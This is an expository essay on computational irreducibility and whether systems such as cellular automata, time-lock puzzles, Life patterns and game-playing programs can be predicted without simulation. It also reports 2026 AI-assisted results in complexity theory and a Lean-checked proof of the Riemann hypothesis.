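One way to extend the result to a simple system is to show that the system can run any program. A cellular automaton is universal if, for every program and input, there is a starting row from which the automaton carries out that program on that input. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would then work for every program, because one could translate the program and its input into a row, apply the shortcut, and translate the output back.

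The time hierarchy theorem rules out a shortcut for the automaton only if the translations between program and automaton take little computation and the automaton does not need many more steps than the program. If the automaton takes t² steps to simulate t steps of a program, a shortcut that reduces t² steps to t does not contradict the theorem.

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal. Matthew Cook proved it in the 1990s while working for him, and published the proof in 2004. Cook did not build a Turing machine out of cells directly. He used a simpler device called a cyclic tag system, which can itself imitate any Turing machine. It has a current word of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words that it goes through in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the current word. If that symbol was 1, it adds the next word on the list to the end, and if it was 0, it skips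 that word. With the list (11, 0) and the starting word 1, the current word develops like this:

1 → 11 → 10 → 011 → 11 → 111

Rule 110 can simulate this because its patterns contain small structures that move at constant speed across a regular background and change when they collide. In Cook's construction, stationary structures in the middle represent the current word, and structures arriving from the right represent the list. When a list word reaches the front of the current word, it passes through if the symbol there is 1, and the collision destroys it if the symbol is 0. Structures arriving from the left then turn the words that got through into new stationary symbols. Most of the difficulty was in finding spacings for which every collision produces the right result.

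Cook's proof requires an endless supply of moving structures, so the starting row must repeat one pattern forever to the left and another forever to the right. The proof therefore does not cover the pattern that Rule 110 produces from a single black cell.

### A particle that can run any program

In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that the motion of a single particle in a three-dimensional field of force can be equivalent to a Turing machine. The exact position of a point can hold unlimited information, just as a tape of 0s and 1s can. Let x be the binary fraction whose digits are the symbol being read and those to its right, and let y be the binary fraction whose digits are the symbols to its left, nearest first. If the machine is reading a 1 followed by 01, x is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. If the two symbols to the left are both 1, y is 0.11 in binary, or 0.75.

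When the machine moves one place to the right, the symbol s it was reading passes from x to y:

new x = 2x − s, new y = (y + s)/2.

In the example, the point (0.625, 0.75) moves to (0.25, 0.875). The operation doubles a square's width, halves its height, cuts it in two and stacks the halves. Suitable forces, or curved and flat mirrors, can do the same to the possible positions of a particle. Writing a new symbol shifts part of the square sideways, and the machine's internal state determines which of several squares the particle is in.

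One region corresponds to the machine having stopped. Deciding whether the particle ever enters that region is equivalent to the halting problem, so no method can do it for every starting position. This is a stronger limit than chaos imposes, because it applies even when the forecaster knows the starting position exactly.

Real particles pose much less of a problem for the theory than Moore's do. In a box one metre wide, an error the width of an atom is about 2^(−33) of the box, so only the nearest 33 or so symbols on each side are reliable. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2012 that a little random noise makes the long-run statistics of a wide range of such systems computable. A proof that a physical forecast is undecidable would therefore have to show that the system can store and protect unlimited information, as a computer with unlimited memory could.

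### P-completeness

Cook's construction had another weakness as evidence that Rule 110 has no shortcut. The methods then known for imitating a Turing machine with a tag system took exponentially many steps, so even a large shortcut for Rule 110 might not have sped up the original program. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster construction, in which the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number the original program takes. They used it to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

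P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input length n. Parallel processors can solve some of these problems much faster. To find the XOR of a million bits, one processor needs 999,999 operations. Half a million processors can finish in 20 rounds by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. NC is the class of problems that parallel processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows at most as a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows at most as a fixed power of n. Predicting Rules 90 and 150 is in NC, because their formulas consist entirely of XORs.

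A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. An NC method for any P-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in P. For Rule 110, the P-complete problem is to find the colour of a given cell after t steps from a given starting row. A method that took (log t)² rounds on a reasonable number of processors would mean that every polynomial-time computation could be sped up in the same way, however much each step seems to depend on the one before. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it.

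Even if P and NC differ, modest speedups remain possible. Running Rule 110 for t steps takes about t rounds if each cell has its own processor. A method that took √t rounds would cut a million rounds to a thousand without putting the problem in NC. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved in 1985 that parallel machines can do any t-step Turing machine computation in about √t steps, although the number of processors may grow exponentially. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that any such computation can also be done with only about √(t log t) units of memory, though this takes much more time.

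P-completeness concerns the worst case over all starting rows, so, like universality, it does not rule out a shortcut for a particular row. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal or P-complete.

### Time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers sometimes want a computation that has no shortcut. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed sending a message into the future with a puzzle that anyone can solve, but only after a long computation. The maker chooses two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. Solvers start with 2 and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so running many computers side by side helps little.

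With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253, and the first ten squarings give

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

After t squarings the exponent of 2 is 2^t. By a theorem of Euler's, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) places, which here is 220. Whoever knows the factors can therefore replace the exponent by its remainder on division by 220. For t = 10 the exponent is 1,024, which leaves 144, and 2^144 also gives 71. For t = 1,000,000, about twenty squarings show that the exponent leaves 56, and 2^56 gives 163. That takes fewer than forty multiplications instead of a million squarings. (With an n this small, the results repeat every 20 squarings and anyone could spot the pattern, but nobody expects that to happen with an n of several hundred digits.)

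In April 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of this kind called LCS35, to mark 35 years of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its n has 616 digits, and solving it requires 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Rivest expected these to take about 35 years, assuming that the solver moved to a faster computer every year. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop processor. Another team, using specialised hardware, was within weeks of finishing a run that took about two months. Both did the squarings one after another, and no one found a way to skip any. The puzzle was solved early because computers did each squaring faster than Rivest had allowed for.

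Rivest needed only about 2,100 squarings to find the answer because he knew the factors. That knowledge, about a thousand bits of information, made the system easy for him while it remained irreducible in practice for Fabrot. A fast program for the puzzle existed all along, with the factors written into it, but only Rivest could have written it. When a forecaster reports that a system has no shortcut, someone else, such as its designer, might still have one.

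Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that a solver who cannot factor n has to do all the squarings. Shor's algorithm would factor n quickly on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating a lot of computing capacity, without a new algorithm. This is a much smaller advance than the one rumoured at the end of November 2026, when an AI company was said to have found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers.

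### What happened to conjectured hardness in 2026

P ≠ NC and the hardness of factoring are conjectures, and conjectures of this kind can be wrong. Several well-known ones were disproved within about a month in the autumn of 2026.

The most prominent was about 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), by which every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than 0. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains on his blog with Bill Gasarch, in Computational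 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps.

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), discovered by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help a forecaster with a real 3-SAT problem. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could hold an input large enough to benefit. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use in practice. The refutation also brings no improvement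 for some related problems, including the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps.

Two other conjectures turned out to be false by small margins. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero. Researchers believed that no method could improve on n² steps by a fixed power of n, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, this would save less than 2% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places was thought to need about n³ steps, but Anthropic reduced this to about n^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers.

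Two years earlier, Gasarch had noted why he believed these conjectures, and he published the notes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He gave three weak reasons for believing the 3SUM conjecture: many people had tried and failed to do better, he thought it was true, and he wished there were a theorem tying 3SUM to a large class of other problems. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to it. The conjecture that P differs from NP has such a theorem, since a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for everything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Gasarch found that theorem more persuasive than the failed attempts.

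By this standard, the case against a dramatic shortcut is stronger for Rule 110 than for Rule 30. A dramatic parallel shortcut for Rule 110 would give one for every problem in P, while the case for Rule 30 rests mainly on the fact that nobody has found a shortcut. A conjecture is also safer if it rules out only enormous savings, because the conjectures that were refuted had ruled out even tiny improvements, and only tiny improvements refuted them.

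#### A shortcut with a proved limit

Matrix multiplication has a known shortcut and a known limit on how far any shortcut can go. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a large matrix as a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller ones, and repeating this at every size, reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. Later work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected that 2 could be reached.

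In October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying n × n matrices with exponent 9/4, and on 24 November it published a proof that no lower exponent is possible. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof gives a bound for every n. Any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, and no method can take fewer than 500 million multiplications or divisions.

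The proof works by contradiction. A method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until they became smaller than a separate theorem allows. The result covers every method that works by arithmetic on the matrix entries, including methods nobody has thought of yet. This restriction makes it easier to prove than a limit on everything a computer could do. Maier notes that the result will not change practical computing, because exponents describe how the work grows for very large matrices.

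Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had been ready to believe 2.25 was the best possible for matrix multiplication if nobody improved on it for 35 days, but had never considered that someone might prove it. He compares this with trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. People were sure that was impossible long before they had any idea what a proof of impossibility would look like. Aaronson's post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes a similar result from the same evening for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The table shows where these problems stood before and after.

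| Problem | Before October 2026 | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, n variables | Believed to need 2^(cn) | 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) |
| 3SUM, n numbers | Believed to need about n² | About n^1.9992 |
| Shortest routes between n places | Believed to need about n³ | About n^2.9995 |
| Multiplying n-by-n matrices | About n^2.37; many hoped for n² | About n^2.25, proved optimal |
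| Fourier transform of N numbers | N log N, the standard since the 1960s | About N √log N, proved optimal |

The time hierarchy theorem does not depend on any conjecture, so none of this affected it. P versus NP was still open at the end of November, but by then Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, it concerns the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, up to a constant in the exponent. That grows faster than any power of n but is far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method.

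#### The price of extra structure

Encryption has always relied on problems that are only conjectured to be hard. Standards bodies had recommended new systems that even quantum computers were not supposed to break, some of which rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The designers chose lattices with extra algebraic structure because these allow shorter keys. On 30 November Anthropic announced that its AI had found a quantum algorithm for such structured problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking years earlier why anyone would take that risk, since a less structured problem is less likely to admit a clever algorithm. The unstructured versions apparently remain unbroken.

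The practical effect is uncertain. The algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in one measure of the problem's size, but *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update by Aaronson that it grows exponentially in another, the rank of the lattice. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer. Even so, the episode supports the rule of thumb that a problem with a lot of unused structure is riskier to assume hard, because shortcuts exploit structure. The shortcut for Rule 90, for example, exploits the way its formula simplifies at powers of two.

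### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, proposed in *A New Kind of Science*, would settle most of these questions at once. The principle is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. A person or computer predicting such a process is also carrying out a computation, which by the principle cannot be more sophisticated than the process itself. Wolfram concludes that the predictor generally cannot reach the result sooner than the system does, and that irreducibility is therefore common.

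Rule 110 is the best evidence for the principle. It is one of the simplest rules that produce complicated patterns, and Cook proved Wolfram's prediction that it would be universal. In 2007 a student, Alex Smith, won a prize from Wolfram for proving that a Turing machine with only two states and three symbols is also universal, given a suitably prepared infinite tape. Both results show that a system with very simple rules can be universal, but not that nearly all complicated-looking systems are.

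Reviewers of the book, including Scott Aaronson, objected that the principle is not a theorem. Its terms "obviously simple" and "sophistication" have no exact definitions, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Any strict version also has known exceptions. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently showed in the 1950s that some undecidable problems are of no use for solving the halting problem, so they lie strictly between the simple and the universal. The word "almost" allows for these exceptions, but it means that any particular system a forecaster is interested in might be an exception too.

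Wolfram's conclusion about prediction also does not follow directly from the principle, because irreducibility is a claim about speed. Two universal systems can compute the same things, but one may take exponentially longer than the other, as Rule 110 did in Cook's original construction.

We can also infer little about typical starting states from universality alone. Suppose we add one more colour, red, to any universal cellular automaton, and make a cell turn red whenever it or a neighbour is red. The new automaton is still universal, because any program can run from a row with no red in it. But if we choose the starting row at random, with each cell having a 1 in 100 chance of being red, a cell is still free of red after 500 steps only if none of the 1,001 cells that could have affected it started red. The probability of that is less than 1 in 20,000, so the forecast "red" is correct for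 almost every cell. Wolfram could reasonably reply that this automaton is artificial, and that Rule 110 shows complicated behaviour from ordinary starting rows too, but that reply rests on observation and not on the proof of universality.

In January 2026, Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* proposed studying empirically whether a computation has a faster program, by listing possible programs and examining what they do. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, describes a search through Turing machines with up to three states and two or three symbols, which found functions that no machine of a given size computes any faster.

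By checking every machine of a certain size, we can find the fastest one that computes a function and prove that no other machine of that size is faster. A larger machine may still be faster, for example because it has enough states to handle several symbols at once. Rule 90 has a shortcut that works with the binary digits of the step number, but a program that uses it is longer than one that just applies the rule. A search that stopped at the length of the direct program would have missed it.

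The principle predicts that Rule 30 is universal, since its behaviour is not obviously simple. A proof of universality would involve starting rows designed to run particular programs. Wolfram's prize question about effort concerns a starting row with one black cell, so it would remain open.

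## Whether running a system explains it

Someone who has run a system for a thousand steps knows what it did in those steps, but may not know why, or what it would have done if something had been different. The result is enough to forecast a fixed system, but anyone who wants to change the system, or reuse an old forecast after conditions have changed, also needs to know what the result depends on.

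### A glider

In Conway's Game of Life, five live cells in the following arrangement form a glider:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. A person who runs this start for 4,000 steps without noticing this gets 4,000 lists of live cells. The last list is correct, but it doesn't explain why there are still exactly five live cells or why they are a thousand rows further down.

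A person who does notice the pattern can replace the lists with one sentence: the glider moves one cell down and one to the right every four steps. The diagram shows that the shape returns once, and because the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, the shape must keep returning as long as no other live cell comes near. Here the explanation is also a shortcut, because a person can find the glider's position after 4,000 steps by dividing by four instead of running the system.

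The sentence about gliders also covers many changes at once. If the glider starts ten cells further left, it will be ten cells further left at every later step. But the sentence doesn't cover changes that break the glider. If you remove the topmost of the five cells, the other four turn within three steps into a ring of six cells that never changes again, and you find that out by running the altered start. Running a system can show what would happen if any one cell were different, but each change takes another run.

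### Derivable only by simulation

Another five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly for hundreds of steps and stops growing after 1,103. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes the grid at step 150, when it contains three square blocks that never change, a small oscillating pattern, two gliders and some unstable clusters. Naming the blocks and gliders explains those parts of the run. Nobody has a better way to account for the unstable clusters than running the rule.

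Bedau uses the R pentomino to illustrate his definition of weak emergence. A macrostate, which is a property of the whole system such as whether it grows without limit, is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rule, its starting state and any later outside influence, but only by simulation. The fact that the R pentomino stops growing is weakly emergent if Bedau is right that there is no other way to derive it. By contrast, anyone can see from the rule that an empty grid never produces a glider, so that fact is not weakly emergent. Bedau means "only" to apply to every possible reasoner. Even an imaginary being with unlimited knowledge of the system would have to simulate it, though it would do so faster than we do.

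Bedau admits that he knows of no proof for the R pentomino and bases the claim on experience. It is hard to say what such a proof should show. Life can run any program, so the halting problem rules out a single method that works for all starting patterns, but it doesn't rule out a quick argument about this one. A program that prints a stored answer would also be quick. The word "simulation" is also a problem, because Bedau defines it as applying the rule repeatedly, and Hashlife can skip most of the steps. The definition is clearer for a question that has an answer at every step n, because a program can't store all the answers.

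Bedau does not think a simulation is a good explanation in itself. He warns that it can contain too much accidental detail for anyone to survey and can obscure a simpler explanation at a higher level. His longest example shows how researchers can use many runs to look for such a simpler explanation. Norman Packard had written a model in which simulated creatures search for food, guided by genes that mutate when the creatures reproduce. Bedau and his colleagues gave each creature an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. Over many runs, the rates tended to fall to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The researchers suspected that rates in this range best balance the need to keep useful genes with the need to try new ones.

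If so, a population that suddenly needed new genes should evolve higher mutation rates. At step 333,333 of one run, the researchers scrambled all the genes that guide behaviour. The creatures became much worse at finding food, and the average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again once they had recovered. An undisturbed run would have shown only that mutation rates fall, whereas scrambling the genes tested a reason why, as an experiment on real organisms would. Still, nobody derived the result from the model's rules.

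### Shorter than the raw data

Bedau acknowledges that his definition does not separate a system's interesting properties from the countless arbitrary ones that also seem to require simulation. Daniel Dennett had already proposed a test that might, in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he examined in what sense beliefs are real. He began with a simpler case, a picture of 900 black and white dots. The dots form five black squares separated by white gaps, but random noise has given some dots the wrong colour.

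Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the squares, which takes little space, and then list the wrong dots. A dot's position takes 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. For noisier pictures, a list of positions is wasteful, and a code based on the entropy of the noise does better:

| Share of dots with the wrong colour | Bits to list their positions | Bits with the best code, on average |
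|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The squares are therefore real at 25% noise, though barely worth mentioning, and are gone at 50%. Giving each picture a name would not shorten the description, because there are 2^900 possible pictures and a typical name would have to be about 900 bits long. A word such as "glider" saves space because the same shape recurs often.

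People often prefer a description that is shorter still and sometimes wrong. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain squares and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time but has to calculate much more. Both make money, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real. Which pattern is better to use depends on how much an error matters and how much calculation is practical.

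The test concerns only the length of a description, however, so Rule 30's centre column passes easily, although predicting it takes a huge computation. A long run of Life passes too, because the rule and the starting pattern describe it completely. Describing the run in terms of gliders makes some of the consequences quicker to work out, but it does not shorten that complete description.

Dennett also values this saving. He describes a Life pattern of about ten trillion cells that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. Someone who recognises it can predict its next move by thinking about chess, without following trillions of cells. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or a stray glider damages the machine, so the saving again comes with some errors.

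In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain calls a macrostate weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation and is also algorithmically compressible. The compressibility condition is meant to pick out worthwhile patterns, but in Kolmogorov's sense it excludes very little, because everything computed from a short rule and a short initial state has a short description. It would exclude more if the description also had to be quick to use.

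### Surprise and irreducibility

*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) divides emergence into an objective and a subjective part. The objective part is that the process is irreducible, which Zwirn defines to mean that every method of computing the outcome must pass through something close to the intermediate states. The subjective part is our surprise, which comes from being unable to follow so many steps in our heads. Zwirn suggests that understanding is partly the ability to simulate something mentally. The patterns that surprise us would not surprise a being that could follow thousands of steps at a glance, but longer runs would.

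This is a plausible account of surprise. But a being that ran 4,000 steps of Life in its head could produce the same 4,000 lists as a computer and still miss the glider. We understand the glider because we see that its shape repeats every four steps, which lets us predict its path through empty space without simulating any further.

One of Zwirn's examples, the glider gun, also seems to lack the objective part. The gun is a pattern that fires a new glider every 30 steps. Hardly anyone would guess this from the starting cells, but after 30 steps of simulation the gun has returned to its original shape and produced one extra glider. From then on, we can predict the gun indefinitely, so its behavior is surprising but not irreducible.

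Langton's ant is a harder case. The ant walks on a grid of black and white squares, turning left on white and right on black. After each turn it changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. On an all-white grid, it wanders with no apparent order for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight road for ever, repeating the same 104 steps. A run proves this for the all-white grid, because once the ant has begun repeating itself with only white squares ahead, nothing can stop it. Zwirn says that nobody can prove it, but the unproved claim is a broader one, that the ant ends up building a road from every starting pattern with finitely many black squares. The run doesn't explain why the road appears at all, or why it takes about 10,000 steps and not 500.

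### Good enough predictions

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. He examines the main precise definitions of irreducibility and finds that each excludes only a very demanding kind of prediction. The halting problem means only that no single method works in all cases. Definitions based on how running time grows apply only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so a supposedly slower method may be faster for any number of steps that matters in practice. Even if exact prediction is intractable, an approximate answer may still be easy to compute.

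He points out that scientists grade predictions on a scale and do not demand perfection. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probability a forecaster gave each outcome and what happened, then averages these sums over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and two is the worst possible score. Suppose it rains ten days in a row and two forecasters each expect rain on six of them. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, and the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. Neither forecaster is perfect, but it would be odd to call the weather simply unpredictable.

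Bedau and Zwirn therefore face a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means that a system can't be predicted perfectly without simulation, every physical system is unpredictable, including a pendulum, and so everything is emergent. If a good approximation counts as a prediction, an irreducible system may be predictable. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, allows for this by holding that a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable at the level of its emergent features. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility then doesn't distinguish emergent systems from others, since no natural system can be predicted in perfect detail.

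His dilemma is convincing for weather or a pinball machine, where nobody knows the starting state exactly, but it is weaker for cellular automata. Anyone can predict a cell of Rule 90 a trillion steps ahead without error, so perfect prediction is possible for some automata, though it may not be for others. He also overstates what approximation offers when he says that irreducibility disappears under coarse-graining. His example is the summary of Rule 110 that goes blank after one round, which predicts only that one five-cell pattern never comes back.

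Bedau and Zwirn therefore need two premises to get from irreducibility to emergence. The first is that the system is irreducible, but Zwirn himself says that nobody has yet proved this of any function. The second is that the property in question is as hard to predict as the system's full state, which is false for the glider gun. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility does not guarantee emergence, and for this he needs only the premise that an imperfect prediction can be good enough. To show that a given system is predictable, he would also need an approximation that answers the question someone is asking, and irreducibility is no reason to expect one.

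A prediction can be reliable without explaining anything. Bedau notes that most random Life grids soon produce a glider. A forecaster could measure the proportion that do and bet on it successfully without knowing why gliders are so common.

### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics now has an example of certainty without a short explanation. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below x with an error that is never much more than √x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general statement. He found the proof with Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

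*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the Lean proof consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein, a number theorist, compiled all of it, confirmed that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker on the 1.5 million definitions and results it depends on. Neither the compilation nor the second checker found an error. The Lean community announced its own confirmation a day after the release.

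The claimed AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came without a paper for human readers. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke, gave the real figure as about 60,000, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought that extracting its ideas would take years, and that Terence Tao ranked it last of three results announced that day by how well people had digested them. A 940-page proof written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared the same day. People could read that one, and within hours some of them, using AI models, had reported problems in it.

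Checking the Lean proof is like running a system, in that the computer goes through every step and the result is certain even if nobody sees why it holds. Parts of an explanation soon followed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, summarises the argument in three stages:

1. Deep results from number theory put an upper bound on certain sums over the primes.
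2. Any exception to the hypothesis on one side of a certain line would push such a sum above the bound.
3. A symmetry then rules out exceptions on the other side.

Its makers also had Lean check the last two stages separately, with the bound as an assumption, which shows that the hypothesis follows from the bound. The bound is the difficult part to prove. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, still a draft, reduces the bound to thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but leaves one arithmetic estimate unproved. A reader can follow the argument as far as these gaps and has to trust Lean for the rest.

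The first proof was much longer than it had to be. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortened by 99.6%"), a news item by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that it shrank from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. That is still far too long for a short explanation, but nobody has shown that the proof can't be shortened further.

Some theorems have only long proofs. If the statement "program p stops" is true, running p until it stops proves it, though the run may be very long. If there were a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof of such a statement, one could decide whether p stops by checking every text up to that limit. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So whatever computable limit one chooses, some of these true statements have no proof within it. To show that the Riemann hypothesis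 has no proof shorter than a thousand lines, one would have to rule out every text below that length, and these are finite in number but far too many to check one by one.

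## Predicting another decision-maker

A person, unlike a storm, may act differently after hearing a forecast of their own behaviour. Suppose someone always does the opposite of what others say they will do. No amount of computing power would let a forecaster correctly tell this person in advance whether they will drink tea or coffee. The forecaster can still be right if the prediction is kept secret. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, suggests putting it in a sealed envelope that the person opens only afterwards. But secrecy does not help if the person can work out the forecast independently, for example by running a copy of the forecaster's program.

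### Two programs that simulate each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins the round if the choices match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. An obvious plan for Player 1 is to run Player 2's program and make the same choice, while Player 2 runs Player 1's program and makes the opposite choice. The following then happens:

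1. Program 1 starts a simulation of Program 2.
2. The simulated Program 2 starts a simulation of Program 1.
3. That Program 1 starts another simulation of Program 2, and so on.

Each simulation waits for the one inside it, so neither program ever reaches the instruction that makes its choice. A faster computer only adds nested simulations more quickly. If each program were limited to 1,000 steps, Program 1 would run out of steps before it had simulated all 1,000 steps of Program 2, because simulating a step takes at least one step.

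In matching pennies, Player 1 tries to match Player 2's choice and Player 2 tries to differ from Player 1's. No method could make both predictions correct, because the two choices would have to be both the same and different. If both programs try to copy each other, both choosing heads and both choosing tails are consistent outcomes, and simulation never determines which one occurs.

### Wolfram's games between programs

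This regress does not arise when players see only each other's past moves. In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Wolfram reported on tournaments of repeated games between very simple programs of this kind. Most were finite-state machines, in which each state specifies a move and the opponent's latest move determines the next state. A machine that copies its opponent's last move, for example, needs only two states.

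Wolfram counted 22 distinct machines with two states and 956 with three, and within each size he played them all against each other. In matching pennies, a player who wins every round averages +1 and one who loses every round averages −1. He also tried larger machines against smaller ones:

| Player | Opponents | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.151 |
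| Best three-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.593 |
| A ten-state machine | All two-state machines | 1 in the long run |
| The same ten-state machine | All three-state machines | 0.603 |

If Player 1 were built to play one known opponent, it could win every round by containing a copy of that opponent, which would need no more states than the original. It is harder for one machine to do well against all 22 opponents. Wolfram found the ten-state winner by making random changes to a machine and keeping those that did not lower its average. The winner settles into different groups of its states against different opponents, so it works rather like several small machines joined together.

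He also ran the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In a common version, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The best two-state machine was "grim trigger", which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, came far down the ranking, although it had won political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous tournament around 1980.

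The two results are compatible because the opponents were different. People had designed the programs in Axelrod's tournament, whereas Wolfram included every machine of a given size, sensible or not. Against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting regardless of the other player's moves, tit-for-tat is always one move late and averages 1.5, while grim trigger soon defects all the time and averages 2. The length of the match also matters. Grim trigger took the lead only after 13 rounds, and the leading three-state machines settled into their final order only after more than 500.

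Wolfram concludes that to learn how such competitions turn out, "there's basically no choice but to run them and see what happens." For finite-state machines this is too strong, as a fact he mentions himself shows. Like Rule 30 on a finite ring, the match must eventually repeat. If one machine has m states and the other n, it does so within m × n rounds, because there are only that many combinations of states. Suppose Player 1 copies Player 2's last move, Player 2 does the opposite of Player 1's last move, and both start with heads:

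| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads |
| Player 2 | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads |

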